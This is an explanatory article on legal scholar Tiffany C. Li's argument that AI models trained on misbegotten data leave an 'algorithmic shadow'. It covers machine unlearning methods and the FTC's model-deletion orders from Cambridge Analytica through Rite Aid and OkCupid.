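# Tiffany C. Li on algorithmic destruction as a legal remedy for AI harms

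## Who is Tiffany C. Li, and how did she come to the problem of deletion in AI?

Tiffany C. Li is an American legal scholar who writes about privacy and artificial intelligence. Her article "Algorithmic Destruction", published in the *SMU Law Review* in 2022, deals with companies that train AI systems on data they had no right to use. Li argues that the trained system keeps an imprint of the data even after the data is deleted, which she calls an algorithmic shadow, and that the law may therefore have to require deleting the system itself. By then the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, had already required such deletion in a few settlements. Li came to this problem through an older question about what a machine would have to do to forget a person who asks to be forgotten.

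Li studied English at the University of California, Los Angeles, earned her law degree at Georgetown in 2014 and then worked for technology organisations. Her July 2026 CV lists a fellowship at the search company Ask.com, a year as legal and privacy fellow at the Wikimedia Foundation (the non-profit behind Wikipedia) and a job as commercial counsel at General Assembly. From 2016 to 2018 she was a resident fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a research centre for law and technology. She then taught at Boston University's technology law clinic (2019 to 2021), the University of New Hampshire (2021 to 2023) and the University of San Francisco (2023 to 2026). During these years she also wrote a technology column for MSNBC and earned a master's degree in AI ethics at Cambridge.

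Li has moved to Southwestern Law School in Los Angeles, where she teaches torts and privacy, according to her faculty page, Southwestern Law School's *Tiffany Li*. Many descriptions still call her a San Francisco professor, including, as of July 2026, the download page for Fosch-Villaronga, Kieseberg and Li's *Humans Forget, Machines Remember* (2017).

### Training, deletion and remedies

An AI model is a program whose numerical settings, called parameters, are learned from data. A developer starts with arbitrary parameters, runs the program on training examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. Over many repetitions, training searches for the parameters θ that minimize the total error ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ), which has one term for each of the n training records, so every record has a small influence on the result. The trained model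 runs without the records, so deleting record 7 from the disk does not change θ, even though record 7 helped determine it.

A simple example is a "model" with one parameter, the average of five salaries: 30, 40, 50, 60 and 120 thousand dollars. The parameter is 60. If the best-paid employee has her salary erased from the file, the remaining four average 45, but the model still gives 60. Anyone with both the file and the model can recover the missing salary, since 5 × 60 − 180 = 120. Records are seldom this easy to recover from a large model, because it blends many records across many parameters. For the same reason, nobody can erase a record by finding one number to blank out. Kolpakov explains in *The AI Right to Unlearn* that a language model holds distributed patterns of statistical association instead of stored text. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) extends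 the point to genetics, where a model trained on one person's genome may also help to identify that person's relatives.

The best-known deletion right is the right to be forgotten in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It lets a person require a "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data, to erase that person's data without undue delay. Any one of six grounds is enough: the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose; the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains; the person objects and there is no overriding reason to keep using the data; the processing was unlawful; another law requires erasure; or an online service collected the data from a child. Exceptions cover free expression, legal duties, public health, some research and legal claims. None of the six grounds mentions models, so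 it is unclear whether erasure extends to parameters that the data has shaped.

Americans have no such right at the federal level. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*, some states grant limited deletion rights that generally don't cover AI models, though California passed a law in 2024, AB 1008, to extend them to AI systems that can output personal information.

A remedy, unlike a right of this sort, is what a court or agency orders once someone has broken the law, or what a company accepts to settle an accusation. Damages compensate a victim for a loss. An injunction forbids or requires some conduct. Disgorgement takes away what the wrongdoer gained. A trader who makes a million dollars on inside information has to surrender it, even if no particular victim can prove a loss. The FTC borrowed this idea when it called an order to delete a model "algorithmic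 disgorgement", reasoning that a model built from wrongly obtained data is itself an ill-gotten gain.

The FTC has this role because the United States has no general federal privacy statute. As Li (2021) notes in *Privacy as/and Civil Rights*, the country has only laws for particular sectors, such as health care and credit reporting, and privacy principles that the FTC has built up case by case. The agency relies mostly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, as when a company promises to delete its users' data but keeps it. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

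Most such cases end in a consent order. The FTC and the company negotiate terms, the company usually admits nothing, and the order binds it for years, with financial penalties for a breach. This is quick and lets the agency obtain terms that a judge might have refused. But no court has ruled on whether the law permits those terms, so a consent order is weak evidence of what the FTC could win in a contested case.

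### "Humans Forget, Machines Remember"

Li presented an early version of her first paper on deletion, *Humans Forget, Machines Remember* (Fosch Villaronga, Kieseberg and Li, 2018), at a conference in March 2017, a little over a year before the GDPR took effect. Two lawyers, Li and Fosch Villaronga, wrote it with Peter Kieseberg, a computer security researcher at SBA Research in Vienna. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who led the work, but the technical half relies on Kieseberg's earlier publications.

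The legal story starts with Google Spain, a case that began in 2010 when Mario Costeja González complained that Google's results brought up an old newspaper item about the auction of his repossessed home. Google replied that the information would stay on the original website whatever Google did. In 2014 the European Court of Justice held that a search engine counts as a data controller, and that people may ask it to remove links to information about them that is inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. This right had to be weighed against others, such as freedom of expression.

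Fosch Villaronga and colleagues think this law relies on a metaphor about human minds. People who ask for public information to become private again are in effect asking others to forget it, as humans do. In their view, lawmakers then treated machine memory as if it were like human memory. The GDPR uses the word "erasure" without defining it, although fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue.

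They use databases, the programs that store and search records, to show where the metaphor fails. Reliable databases meet four conditions known as ACID. Atomicity means an operation happens completely or not at all. Consistency means each operation leaves the database in a valid state. Isolation keeps simultaneous operations from interfering with each other, and durability means data survives a crash. To meet these conditions, and to let operators undo mistakes, a database keeps logs of past changes. Companies also keep backups and copies in other locations. A personal record may therefore be stored in many places, and overwriting it inside a transaction log can break the database.

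Even the main copy remains after an ordinary delete command. In MySQL, a widely used database, records sit in a chain in which each one points to the next, and a search follows the pointers until it finds its target or reaches the end. To delete a record, MySQL redirects the pointer that led to it, so that searches skip it, and adds it to a second chain of reusable space. The data stays on the disk until the database writes over it, which can take a long time because adding new data at the end is often faster than looking for gaps. This resembles Google Spain, though Fosch Villaronga and colleagues do not make the comparison. In that case, the court had an entry removed from an index while the underlying page stayed where it was.

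"Deletion" could therefore mean removal from the search index, overwriting on the disk, removal from logs and backups, or removal from every internal mechanism, and the law does not specify which. This is the most solid part of the paper, but it concerns stored copies, which a company can destroy if it accepts the expense and disruption. The MySQL example has no bearing on whether the influence of data can be removed from a trained model.

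The evidence on learning systems is more limited. Fosch Villaronga and colleagues rely on one experiment and report that deleting single data points had no large-scale effect on the results. They caution that the experimenters chose the points at random, whereas people who request erasure might have something in common.

The experiment was closer to that worry than they suggest. In *The Right to Be Forgotten*, Malle, Kieseberg and colleagues (2016) trained four standard classifiers on 30,162 records from the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They identified the three attribute values that pointed most strongly to a high income and the three that pointed most strongly to a low one. For each of the six, they deleted 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the rows with that value, so the deletions were not random with respect to these attributes. They then ran the classifiers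 again on each of the 30 reduced datasets and measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the high earners and raises few false alarms.

The effect on performance depended heavily on whose data was deleted. Deleting rows marked by a low-income attribute left performance steady or slightly better, which surprised the experimenters. Performance fell linearly as rows with large capital gains were deleted, and for the other two high-income attributes it seemed to collapse at the higher rates of deletion. So deleting a few people's data may have little effect on a model, but performance can drop sharply if a whole informative group is removed.

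Malle and colleagues also tested anonymisation as an alternative to deletion. They blurred the census records until each was indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others, for values of k from 3 to 19. Scores dropped steeply at k = 3 and more gradually as k increased. Overall, selective deletion lowered scores less than anonymisation did, so honouring erasure requests looked better for a company than blurring everyone's data in advance.

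The experiment has a more basic limit for Li's later argument. Malle and colleagues reran their classifiers after each deletion, so they measured how much erasure degrades the next model but did not examine what the old model retains. Early in their paper, they wrote that databases prepared for machine learning often hold fragments with no link back to the original person, which makes it impossible to delete the right fragments, "not to mention the statistical/parametric results" that algorithms derive from them. The company might have to rebuild the whole database after every request. This is close to the idea of an algorithmic shadow, but they mentioned it only as an aside.

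Fosch Villaronga and colleagues then consider ways to make deletion unnecessary, and find none of them ready. Computing on encrypted data was far too slow. Replacing names with placeholders does not help legally, because the GDPR still treats the result as personal data. They make modest requests of lawmakers and never propose deleting a model. They want regulators to publish guidance that gets companies to collect less, as the Dutch authority did when it advised covering the photo and citizen number on copies of identity documents. They also want regulators to clarify which forms of deletion suffice, and to consider whether other protections could satisfy the spirit of the right. Examples include keeping data in separate silos and differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that no one person's data changes the output much. Technical standards could supply the detail, backed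 by binding law.

Their conclusion that it "may be impossible for AI to truly 'forget'", at least in the sense the right requires, goes well beyond this evidence. A later paper on the same problem, *Eternal Sunshine of the Mechanical Mind* (2024), calls the work seminal but objects that its reasoning still treats data as if it were stored in a table or database, which may not describe machine learning. That objection seems right. The 2018 paper established that the law had not defined erasure for computers, but it still needed an argument that a model retains its training data after every copy has been deleted.

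### Her wider view of privacy

Li's other writing shows why she cares about what happens to data after it is collected. In *Privacy as/and Civil Rights*, published in 2022 in a journal volume dated 2021, Li observes that American law treats privacy as a liberty against the state, a ground for private lawsuits or a consumer interest. She argues that none of these approaches addresses the fact that privacy violations fall hardest on people who already face discrimination. She wants privacy to be a positive right that obliges government to create the conditions for it, and wants people to be able to bring civil rights claims over unequal violations.

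One of her examples is a lawsuit in which the National Fair Housing Alliance accused Facebook of letting advertisers hide housing ads from users of certain races. Li classes the exclusion as a privacy harm "downstream" of data collection, because the targeting depended on data Facebook had gathered about its users. She classes the use of data in machine learning the same way. If harm arises there, a right to erase one's own data comes too late for most of the people affected. However, her proposals in the article are new legal claims and a federal privacy law, and she does not mention destroying models. Allen and Muhawe (2025) have since examined the movement she belongs to in *Is Privacy Really a Civil Right?* and urged its members to be clearer about the limits of the idea. Li says they engage with her article favourably, with some disagreement.

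In *Ending the AI Race*, Li (2025) criticises treating AI as a contest between countries that one side must win. She argues that regulatory competition disadvantages already marginalised people and reinforces global inequality, and proposes that governments and other parties make rules together. This is a change from 2018, when she and her co-authors warned European lawmakers to bear in mind the "economic race" with the United States and China, whose data laws were looser.

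Li does not object to all training on personal data. Her 2023 CV describes a draft called "Fair Algorithmic Use", which starts from the complaint that privacy law blocks many beneficial uses of personal data in AI. She modelled her proposal on fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Li proposed a similar four-factor test for personal data, though her summary does not name the factors. The draft is known only from that CV, and her CVs from October 2024 and July 2026 do not list it as a draft or a publication. By October 2024 she was working on "Not Another AI Copyright Paper", which argued that scholars and policymakers rely too much on copyright to solve AI's problems, and that this helps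 Hollywood and the large technology companies while neglecting labour, consumer protection and privacy.

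## What does "Algorithmic Destruction" argue?

Li's 2022 article gives a reason, missing from the 2018 paper, to think that erasing records is not enough once a company has trained a model on them. She argues that because the algorithmic shadow outlasts the data, rights that cover only the data miss a class of privacy harms, and the law needs new remedies. She proposes deleting the model itself, which she thinks could work both as an individual right and as an enforcement tool for regulators.

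### The algorithmic shadow

Li defines the shadow as "the persistent imprint of training data" that a developer has fed into a model and used to refine it.

A shorter version of the salary example, again an illustration, shows how to measure the shadow. Suppose a model stores the average of four salaries, 40, 50, 60 and 90, which is 60. Erasing the 90 from the database leaves the stored average at 60, while retraining the model on the other three salaries gives 50. The difference of 10 is the shadow of the erased salary.

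Shadows can also be tiny. If the 90 joins 999,999 other records that average 50, it moves the average from 50 to 50.00004, and rounding to two decimal places hides the change. Large generative models are less predictable than averages, because they blend most of their training data but can repeat some passages word for word. Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that people who ask a company to remove their data from the training set often expect this to stop the model from repeating it.

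"Shadow" can therefore mean that a record influenced the model, or that someone could recover the record from it. Belkadi and Jasserand (2023) object in *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint* that Li and other legal scholars neither ran nor relied on any experiments that could reveal a model's contents. Li hardly needs an experiment to show influence, since it follows from how training works. But the objection is fair when applied to recovering data, because whether a particular person's data can be recovered from a particular model is an empirical question.

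Li presents both the shadow and algorithmic destruction as new to legal scholarship, though each had a precursor. In 2018, Veale, Binns and Edwards asked whether a model could count as personal data, given attacks that extract information from it. Rebecca Slaughter, then at the FTC, and two colleagues described algorithmic disgorgement in a law journal in 2021, though Li was already presenting her paper in January of that year. Her contribution was to connect the two ideas by making the shadow the reason for deleting the model.

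The FTC never gave that reason. Belkadi and Jasserand note that its settlements never mention traces of personal data inside models, and compare its approach to the rule that excludes evidence the police obtained illegally. On that view, a company must delete a model because of how it got the data, whether or not any trace remains in the model. Li's account is better read as a separate justification for these orders than as an explanation of why the FTC issued them.

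### From shadow to harm

The third step in Li's argument is that data deletion rights do not solve the privacy harms that shadows cause. She has some support from Stanford Law School, which describes traditional data protection law as built around records that a person can have located and erased, a design that poorly fits how AI processes genomic data. Li made a related case in April 2022 on the podcast of Techdirt, a technology news site. According to the episode description in Metacast's *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), she discussed how deletion affects trained models and how policymakers ignore the problem.

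Still, an imprint alone is not a harm. If nobody can extract the record and the model is never used on the person it came from, their complaint is that a company keeps benefiting from data it should no longer have. That may be a real wrong, but it is different from having their medical history exposed.

In a one-sentence summary of the article in her 2023 CV, Li refers particularly to harms from the shadow that remains in a "biased" model. Suppose a lender trains a model on old decisions in which its staff turned down most applicants from one district. If an applicant from the district has her record erased, the model still scores her and her neighbours as before, including neighbours who never gave the lender any data.

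The lending case supports Li's claim that erasing records is too weak. Removing one person's shadow would also be too weak, because thousands of other records contain the same pattern, and retraining without the applicant's record would produce almost the same model. Deleting the whole model would stop the unfair scoring, at least until the lender trained another on the same files. So the harm that Li's summary emphasises has little to do with the imprint of any one person's data, even though her definition describes that imprint.

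### A right and an enforcement tool

Li defines algorithmic destruction as "deletion of models or algorithms trained on misbegotten data". The word "algorithms" is somewhat problematic because an algorithm can be the same with or without the misbegotten data. In the averaging example, the algorithm is the instruction to add up the numbers and divide by how many there are, whether or not the 90 was ever in the file. Only the result, 60, carries a shadow. DataEthics.eu's *Fruits of Deception* makes this criticism of the FTC's orders, which also cover algorithms, and adds that a company can replace an algorithm fairly easily. For similar reasons, Wilf-Townsend (2025) prefers the name "model deletion" in *The Deletion Remedy*.

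The definition's only condition is "misbegotten", which suits an enforcement tool. A regulator finds that a company obtained data unlawfully and orders it to delete what it made from the data. But Li also wants destruction to be available as a right, which Wilf-Townsend quotes her describing as a "privacy right to be included in privacy laws". The condition fits a right less well, because under the GDPR a person can demand erasure of data that a company collected lawfully, for instance by withdrawing consent, and that data leaves as large a shadow as stolen data would.

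If the algorithmic shadow justifies the remedy, the right should extend to lawfully collected data, and any one of a million people could demand a model's destruction by changing their mind. The right can stay narrow if it rests on the company's wrongdoing instead, but then the shadow adds little to the justification. The enforcement version avoids this problem because it depends on a violation.

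Li describes destruction as an "alternative, or perhaps supplementary" remedy. "Supplementary" is the better description, because a company that deleted its model but kept the data could train the model again.

According to DataEthics.eu, which discussed the article before publication, Li also argued that destroying a model is more effective than deleting data but does not correct the privacy harms that victims have already suffered. If a model has revealed someone's diagnosis to her employer, deleting the model prevents further disclosures but does not undo the first. Belkadi and Jasserand report that Ehsan and colleagues similarly concluded, in a 2022 paper on what they called the algorithmic imprint, that the harm an algorithm causes may outlast the algorithm. Victims would still need damages or some other form of repair.

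### Destroying a model and making it forget

The article's abstract says algorithmic destruction is "also known as algorithmic disgorgement or machine unlearning". Wilf-Townsend lists algorithmic destruction, algorithmic disgorgement, model destruction and model disgorgement as names for the same kind of order. He does not include machine unlearning, and Li should not have either, because unlearning is meant to remove the influence of some data while keeping the model. Cooper and colleagues accordingly treat deleting an entire model as separate from, and more far-reaching than, removing particular training data.

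Like Li, some computer scientists mix the terms, using "model disgorgement" for techniques that only reduce the effect of the data. But the difference matters for her fourth step, where she argues from the failure of data deletion to the need for a new remedy. Someone who accepts that shadows cause harm could still ask why the company should lose the whole model if it could remove the shadow instead.

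Deleting the model in the averaging example removes the 60, including the contribution of the three people who never objected. Carrying out the order costs almost nothing, but the company loses everything it spent on training. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a 2023 study of copyright and generative AI, calls deletion "an exceptionally harsh remedy" for that reason. It also compares deletion with a permanent ban on using the model, under which the company could keep the model in storage in case the law changed or the copyright owners agreed to a licence. Deletion differs from such a ban mainly in that the company cannot undo it.

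Deleting a model is the surest way to remove its algorithmic shadow, the trace left by its training data, provided the company finds every copy. Developers save intermediate versions during training and build new models from old ones. DataEthics.eu warns that one tainted dataset may have gone into several models that interact in complex ways, so a company with poor records may not know what it has to delete.

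**Retraining** the model from scratch without the disputed record gives 50 in the example. The 90 has no effect on the new model, which still retains what the company learned from the other records.

Success is harder to define for real models because training usually involves chance, such as random starting parameters and a random order of examples. Zachary Izzo, who has worked on methods for deleting data from models, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that for many complicated models, retraining can produce a completely different model "even if you delete zero people". Comparing the parameters before and after deletion is therefore a poor way to tell whether a record has been removed.

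Computer scientists deal with this by comparing probabilities. Let R be the model that a developer would get by retraining without the record, and U the model that an unlearning method produces. Both are random. Unlearning is exact if U and R have the same probability of landing in any given set S of possible models. A weaker standard allows a small gap:

P(U in S) ≤ e^ε × P(R in S) + δ

The same must hold with U and R swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. When both ε and δ are zero, unlearning is exact. The definition applies to the whole procedure, so nobody can check it just by looking at one finished model.

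Retraining meets the exact standard but can be very expensive. In a talk published by the University of Washington School of Law, the legal scholar Jevan Hutson gave a figure of 184,000 GPU hours for one model. A GPU is the type of processor developers use for training, and 184,000 hours is 21 years on a single GPU, or nearly eight days on a thousand of them. If a hundred people a year asked for erasure, retraining for each request would take 18.4 million GPU hours. Handling the requests in monthly batches would cut this to 2.2 million, but some people would have to wait.

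A developer can reduce the retraining that deletion requires by splitting the training data into separate groups in advance, training a small model on each and combining their answers. Suppose one group holds 40 and 50, with an average of 45, and the other holds 60 and 90, with an average of 75. If the owner of the 90 asks for erasure, the developer retrains only the second group's model, which now gives an average of 60. Weighting the averages by the number of records in each group gives (2 × 45 + 1 × 60) ÷ 3 = 50, the same as full retraining. The method requires extra storage and does not help with a model trained in one piece.

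**Approximate unlearning.** Other methods start from the finished model and estimate how its parameters would have differed without the record. The average can show how. It is the number θ that minimises the sum of squared errors:

(40 − θ)² + (50 − θ)² + (60 − θ)² + (90 − θ)²

At θ = 60 the slopes of the four terms cancel out. The term for the 90 has a slope of −2 × (90 − 60) = −60, so the other three have a combined slope of +60. Without the 90, the error therefore falls as θ decreases. The combined slope of the remaining terms drops by 6 for each unit θ moves down, so a single step of 60 ÷ 6 = 10 units brings it to zero at θ = 50, the same answer retraining would give.

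A common shortcut uses the rate of change for all four terms, which is 8, because recomputing it after every request takes a lot of computation. The step is then 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5, and the model ends up at 52.5, so a quarter of the shadow remains. For an average of many records, the shortcut makes little difference. Such estimates become unreliable in large neural networks, because the slopes change irregularly as the parameters move, and a full table of how they change would need a billion times a billion entries for a model with a billion parameters.

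Hutson's alternative to the 184,000 GPU hours was Fisher scrubbing, which took one GPU hour. The technique obscures the influence of the unwanted data by adding random noise to the parameters, with more noise where the remaining data depends on them least. Hutson stresses that the removal is only probabilistic, so nobody can be certain that all the influence has gone.

**Output suppression.** Some researchers also count filters as unlearning, such as one that makes a chatbot refuse to answer questions about a named person. In the averaging example, the model would still hold 60, but a second program would hide it. This may protect the person from exposure while the filter works, but the shadow remains in the model.

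### How well does unlearning work?

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*, reviewed the technical literature to see whether unlearning could satisfy privacy law. They found no dependable method that needs little computing. Exact methods offer rigorous guarantees but often need a lot of computing. Approximate methods and filters need less and are easier to use on a large scale, but they are often too imprecise to fully satisfy the GDPR's right to be forgotten. They suggest exact or certified methods for legally significant requests, whose results providers may have to defend in an audit, and lighter filters for everyday safety.

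They also warn that traces may persist even when a model behaves like one that never saw the data. That seems too strong if they mean traces of the deleted record, because a model indistinguishable from one trained without the record contains nothing that comes from it. Any remaining pattern comes from other people's data, as in the lending example. Such a pattern can still harm the person, but unlearning that person's record won't prevent it.

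In experimental work they cite, Min Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that differences between the original model and the unlearned one can leak information about the deleted data. They used membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. The averaging example shows why even perfect unlearning can leak data. Someone who knows that the average was 60 for four people and is now 50 for three can calculate the deleted number, 4 × 60 − 3 × 50 = 90. The attack depends on access to the old model, so a developer who retrains also has to destroy the previous version and hope that nobody outside has kept a copy or a record of its answers.

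Hutson and colleagues mention another problem, which Shumailov and colleagues named "ununlearning" in 2024. A prompt can reintroduce information that a developer removed from a generative model's parameters. If a user pastes in an old newspaper story about a man's bankruptcy, the model can summarise it and answer questions about it, even if the story was never in its training data. Model deletion would prevent this only by removing the tool altogether, and the user could turn to another model. Removing a shadow therefore cannot guarantee what a model will output about someone, though this is not evidence of a lasting shadow, since the information comes from the prompt.

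This evidence supports the first half of Li's argument. Deleting the data leaves the shadow in place, and the methods that remove it from a large model with little computation do not give the certainty that a legal right would seem to require. Yet for one person's data, her reasoning leads to a milder remedy than the one in her title. The company could retrain without the record and destroy the old model. That would remove the person's influence as completely as permanently withdrawing the product would, though the expense might lead some companies to give up the model anyway.

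The two remedies have the same effect when all of the training data was obtained unlawfully. A company that took every photograph in its dataset without permission has nothing left to retrain on, so an order to remove the data's influence requires deleting the model. If only one photograph in a million was unlawful, the company could retrain and keep nearly the same product, and a regulator who wanted to take that product away would need a reason other than the algorithmic shadow.

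## When have regulators or courts ordered a model deleted?

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019. The company did not defend that case, and the FTC's other best-known deletion orders were settlements, so none of these cases tested the remedy against a company that contested it. Copyright owners have since asked courts to destroy generative AI models under copyright law.

### The first three orders

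Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that wanted to predict voters' personalities from their Facebook activity. Its partner Aleksandr Kogan ran a survey app that collected answers and Facebook "likes" from roughly 250,000 people. He used this data to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone, which let him score at least 50 million of their Facebook friends who had never taken the survey. Commissioner Noah Phillips recounts in *Opinion of the Commission* that half of the participants at first refused to give the app access to their profiles. The app then promised not to download any identifiable information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs anyway.

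The FTC found this deceptive. Its *Final Order* of 25 November 2019 required the company to destroy the data and any work product that came even partly from it, "including any algorithms or equations". The order took effect 60 days after the FTC served it. From that date, the company had ten days to destroy the material and 30 days to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Both periods started later for any data held by the UK's privacy regulator. A separate clause permanently barred the company from using or benefiting from the data or anything derived from it.

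The commissioners decided this case rather than settling it, but nobody contested it. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, so under the agency's rules the commissioners could treat the allegations as true. The bankruptcy trustee commented only on the draft order, and the resulting changes concerned access to company records. Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, had already agreed to destroy algorithms derived from the data, in settlements that the FTC published for comment in July 2019.

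The second case involved Everalbum, a company still in business, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition technology. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition automatically for most users, who could not turn it off, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum settled in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final that May.

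The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* introduced the term "Affected Work Product", meaning any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information, including photographs, from Ever's users. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts and 90 days to delete the models, and it had to swear to each deletion. The company could keep material that another law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

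The order was stricter about models than about the data Everalbum built them from. The company also had to delete its "face embeddings", the strings of numbers that represent a person's face, except those of users who gave express consent within the 90 days. The clause on models had no such exception. If 99% of users had consented, Everalbum could have kept their embeddings and trained a new model on their photos, but it would still have had to delete the old one.

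Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion requirement an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication. He contrasted it with settlements in which Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms they had developed with the data. Everalbum paid nothing, so deletion was the part of the order most likely to hurt the company. The law firm Perkins Coie explained at the time that the FTC cannot obtain civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5, though breaching the settlement could cost Everalbum more than $43,000 per violation.

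The third case concerned Kurbo, a weight-management app that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, bought in 2018. It invited children as young as eight to record their weight, meals and exercise. US law requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), filed at the FTC's request, Kurbo's sign-up screen made it apparent to children that they could register without a parent by claiming to be at least 13. Hundreds of users later corrected their ages to under 13 and kept their access. Of the more than 279,500 people who used the service up to February 2020, at least 18,600 had recorded ages under 13.

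The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part from the children's data, and they again had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement. Violating the children's privacy rule carries civil penalties, which is why WW paid and Everalbum did not. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the government never alleged that either company had trained an algorithm on this data, and that nobody had identified any model to delete. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, nevertheless said in a statement released by the U.S. Department of Justice that the order required the companies to "destroy any algorithms derived from" the data.

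A federal judge approved the Kurbo order on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC (2022). In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2022), both sides asked the judge to sign terms they had already negotiated, so the approval did not test the remedy either.

Li concludes from this early enforcement that algorithmic destruction "has emerged" as a remedy, and presents it as an answer to the harms of algorithmic shadows. In a conference draft, *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, Hutson and Winters (2022) count the same three orders and similarly conclude that the FTC "now wields" algorithmic disgorgement. The orders show that the agency was willing to demand deletion and that companies would agree to it. They give less support to Li's view that the purpose of deletion is to address algorithmic shadows, because in Kurbo the FTC obtained a deletion clause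 without knowing whether any model, and so any shadow, existed.

### The FTC's claimed authority

The FTC Act lets the agency order a company to "cease and desist" from an unfair or deceptive practice. On its face, this is a power to stop conduct, with no mention of destroying what the conduct produced. In the Cambridge Analytica opinion, Phillips relies on Supreme Court decisions that let the FTC prohibit more than the exact practice it found, in order to prevent similar violations, which lawyers call "fencing in". He then describes the clause on algorithms in one sentence without arguing for it separately. That is understandable in an uncontested case, but it gives later cases little reasoning to use.

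The FTC gave a similar explanation for the Everalbum order in a letter responding to a public comment on the settlement. It described the order as a way to address the company's conduct and prevent the same or similar acts in the future. Prevention is a plausible reason to delete a model, because a company that can keep what it made from deceptively obtained data has a reason to deceive people again. But courts have limited fencing in since at least 1946, when the Supreme Court held in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* that a remedy must have a reasonable relation to the unlawful practices. That relation is close if a company lied to obtain the photographs on which it trained a model, but weaker if the lie concerned something else.

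Everalbum could have raised that objection, because the FTC charged it with misleading users about the face recognition feature and about deleting their photos, but did not charge the training as a violation. The law firm Perkins Coie thought it unusual for so much of a remedy to address "uncharged" conduct. The connection between the charges and the remedy was even weaker in Kurbo, where the complaint did not mention training.

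The name "algorithmic disgorgement" also creates a legal difficulty for the FTC. In April 2021, between Everalbum's settlement and the final order, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions in federal court, does not let it obtain monetary relief such as disgorgement. Deleting a model transfers no money, so the FTC could defend it as an injunction, but it would then have to show that deletion prevents future violations. Calling the model an ill-gotten gain would invite comparison with disgorgement, which the Court had just ruled out under that section.

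These arguments remain untested because the companies gave up the chance to make them. Everalbum, for example, waived all rights to seek judicial review.

### Ring and Rite Aid

The FTC used the remedy more widely in 2023. In May it accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of using the videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete videos and face data obtained before 2018, along with any work product derived from the videos. Unlike in Kurbo, the FTC objected to the training itself, so the deletion matched the accusation more closely.

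That December, the FTC brought a case against Rite Aid over how its facial recognition system affected customers. The pharmacy chain had used the system in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers, and that these errors were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected for the system and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

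The Rite Aid order is the closest the FTC came to addressing the harms from biased models that Li emphasises. Deletion alone would have left the retailer free to buy another system, which the ban prevented for five years. Rite Aid agreed to these terms while in bankruptcy, so this case did not produce a contested ruling either.

### A change of attitude in 2026

On 30 March 2026 FTC Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* presents this as a sign that the agency might abandon them. Meador also said "all options are definitely on the table", though he added that a remedy has to solve the problem. The article associates such deletions with Khan, who became chair in June 2021. But the FTC had already issued the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum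 orders, and had announced both cases under Joseph Simons, a Republican chair. The scepticism in 2026 therefore departed from the approach of the agency's earlier Republican leadership as well as Khan's.

The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. In 2014 OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos, with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice*, the FTC alleged that sharing the data contradicted OkCupid's privacy policy. Clarifai later deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, but accounts differ on whether the FTC ordered the deletion.

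The terms of the FTC's settlement with OkCupid and Match indicate that it did not order a model deleted. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the order prohibits the two companies from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data. PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* (2026) also describes a permanent ban on misrepresentation as the core of the settlement, and adds that the companies admitted nothing and waived their right to appeal. Clarifai was not a defendant, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

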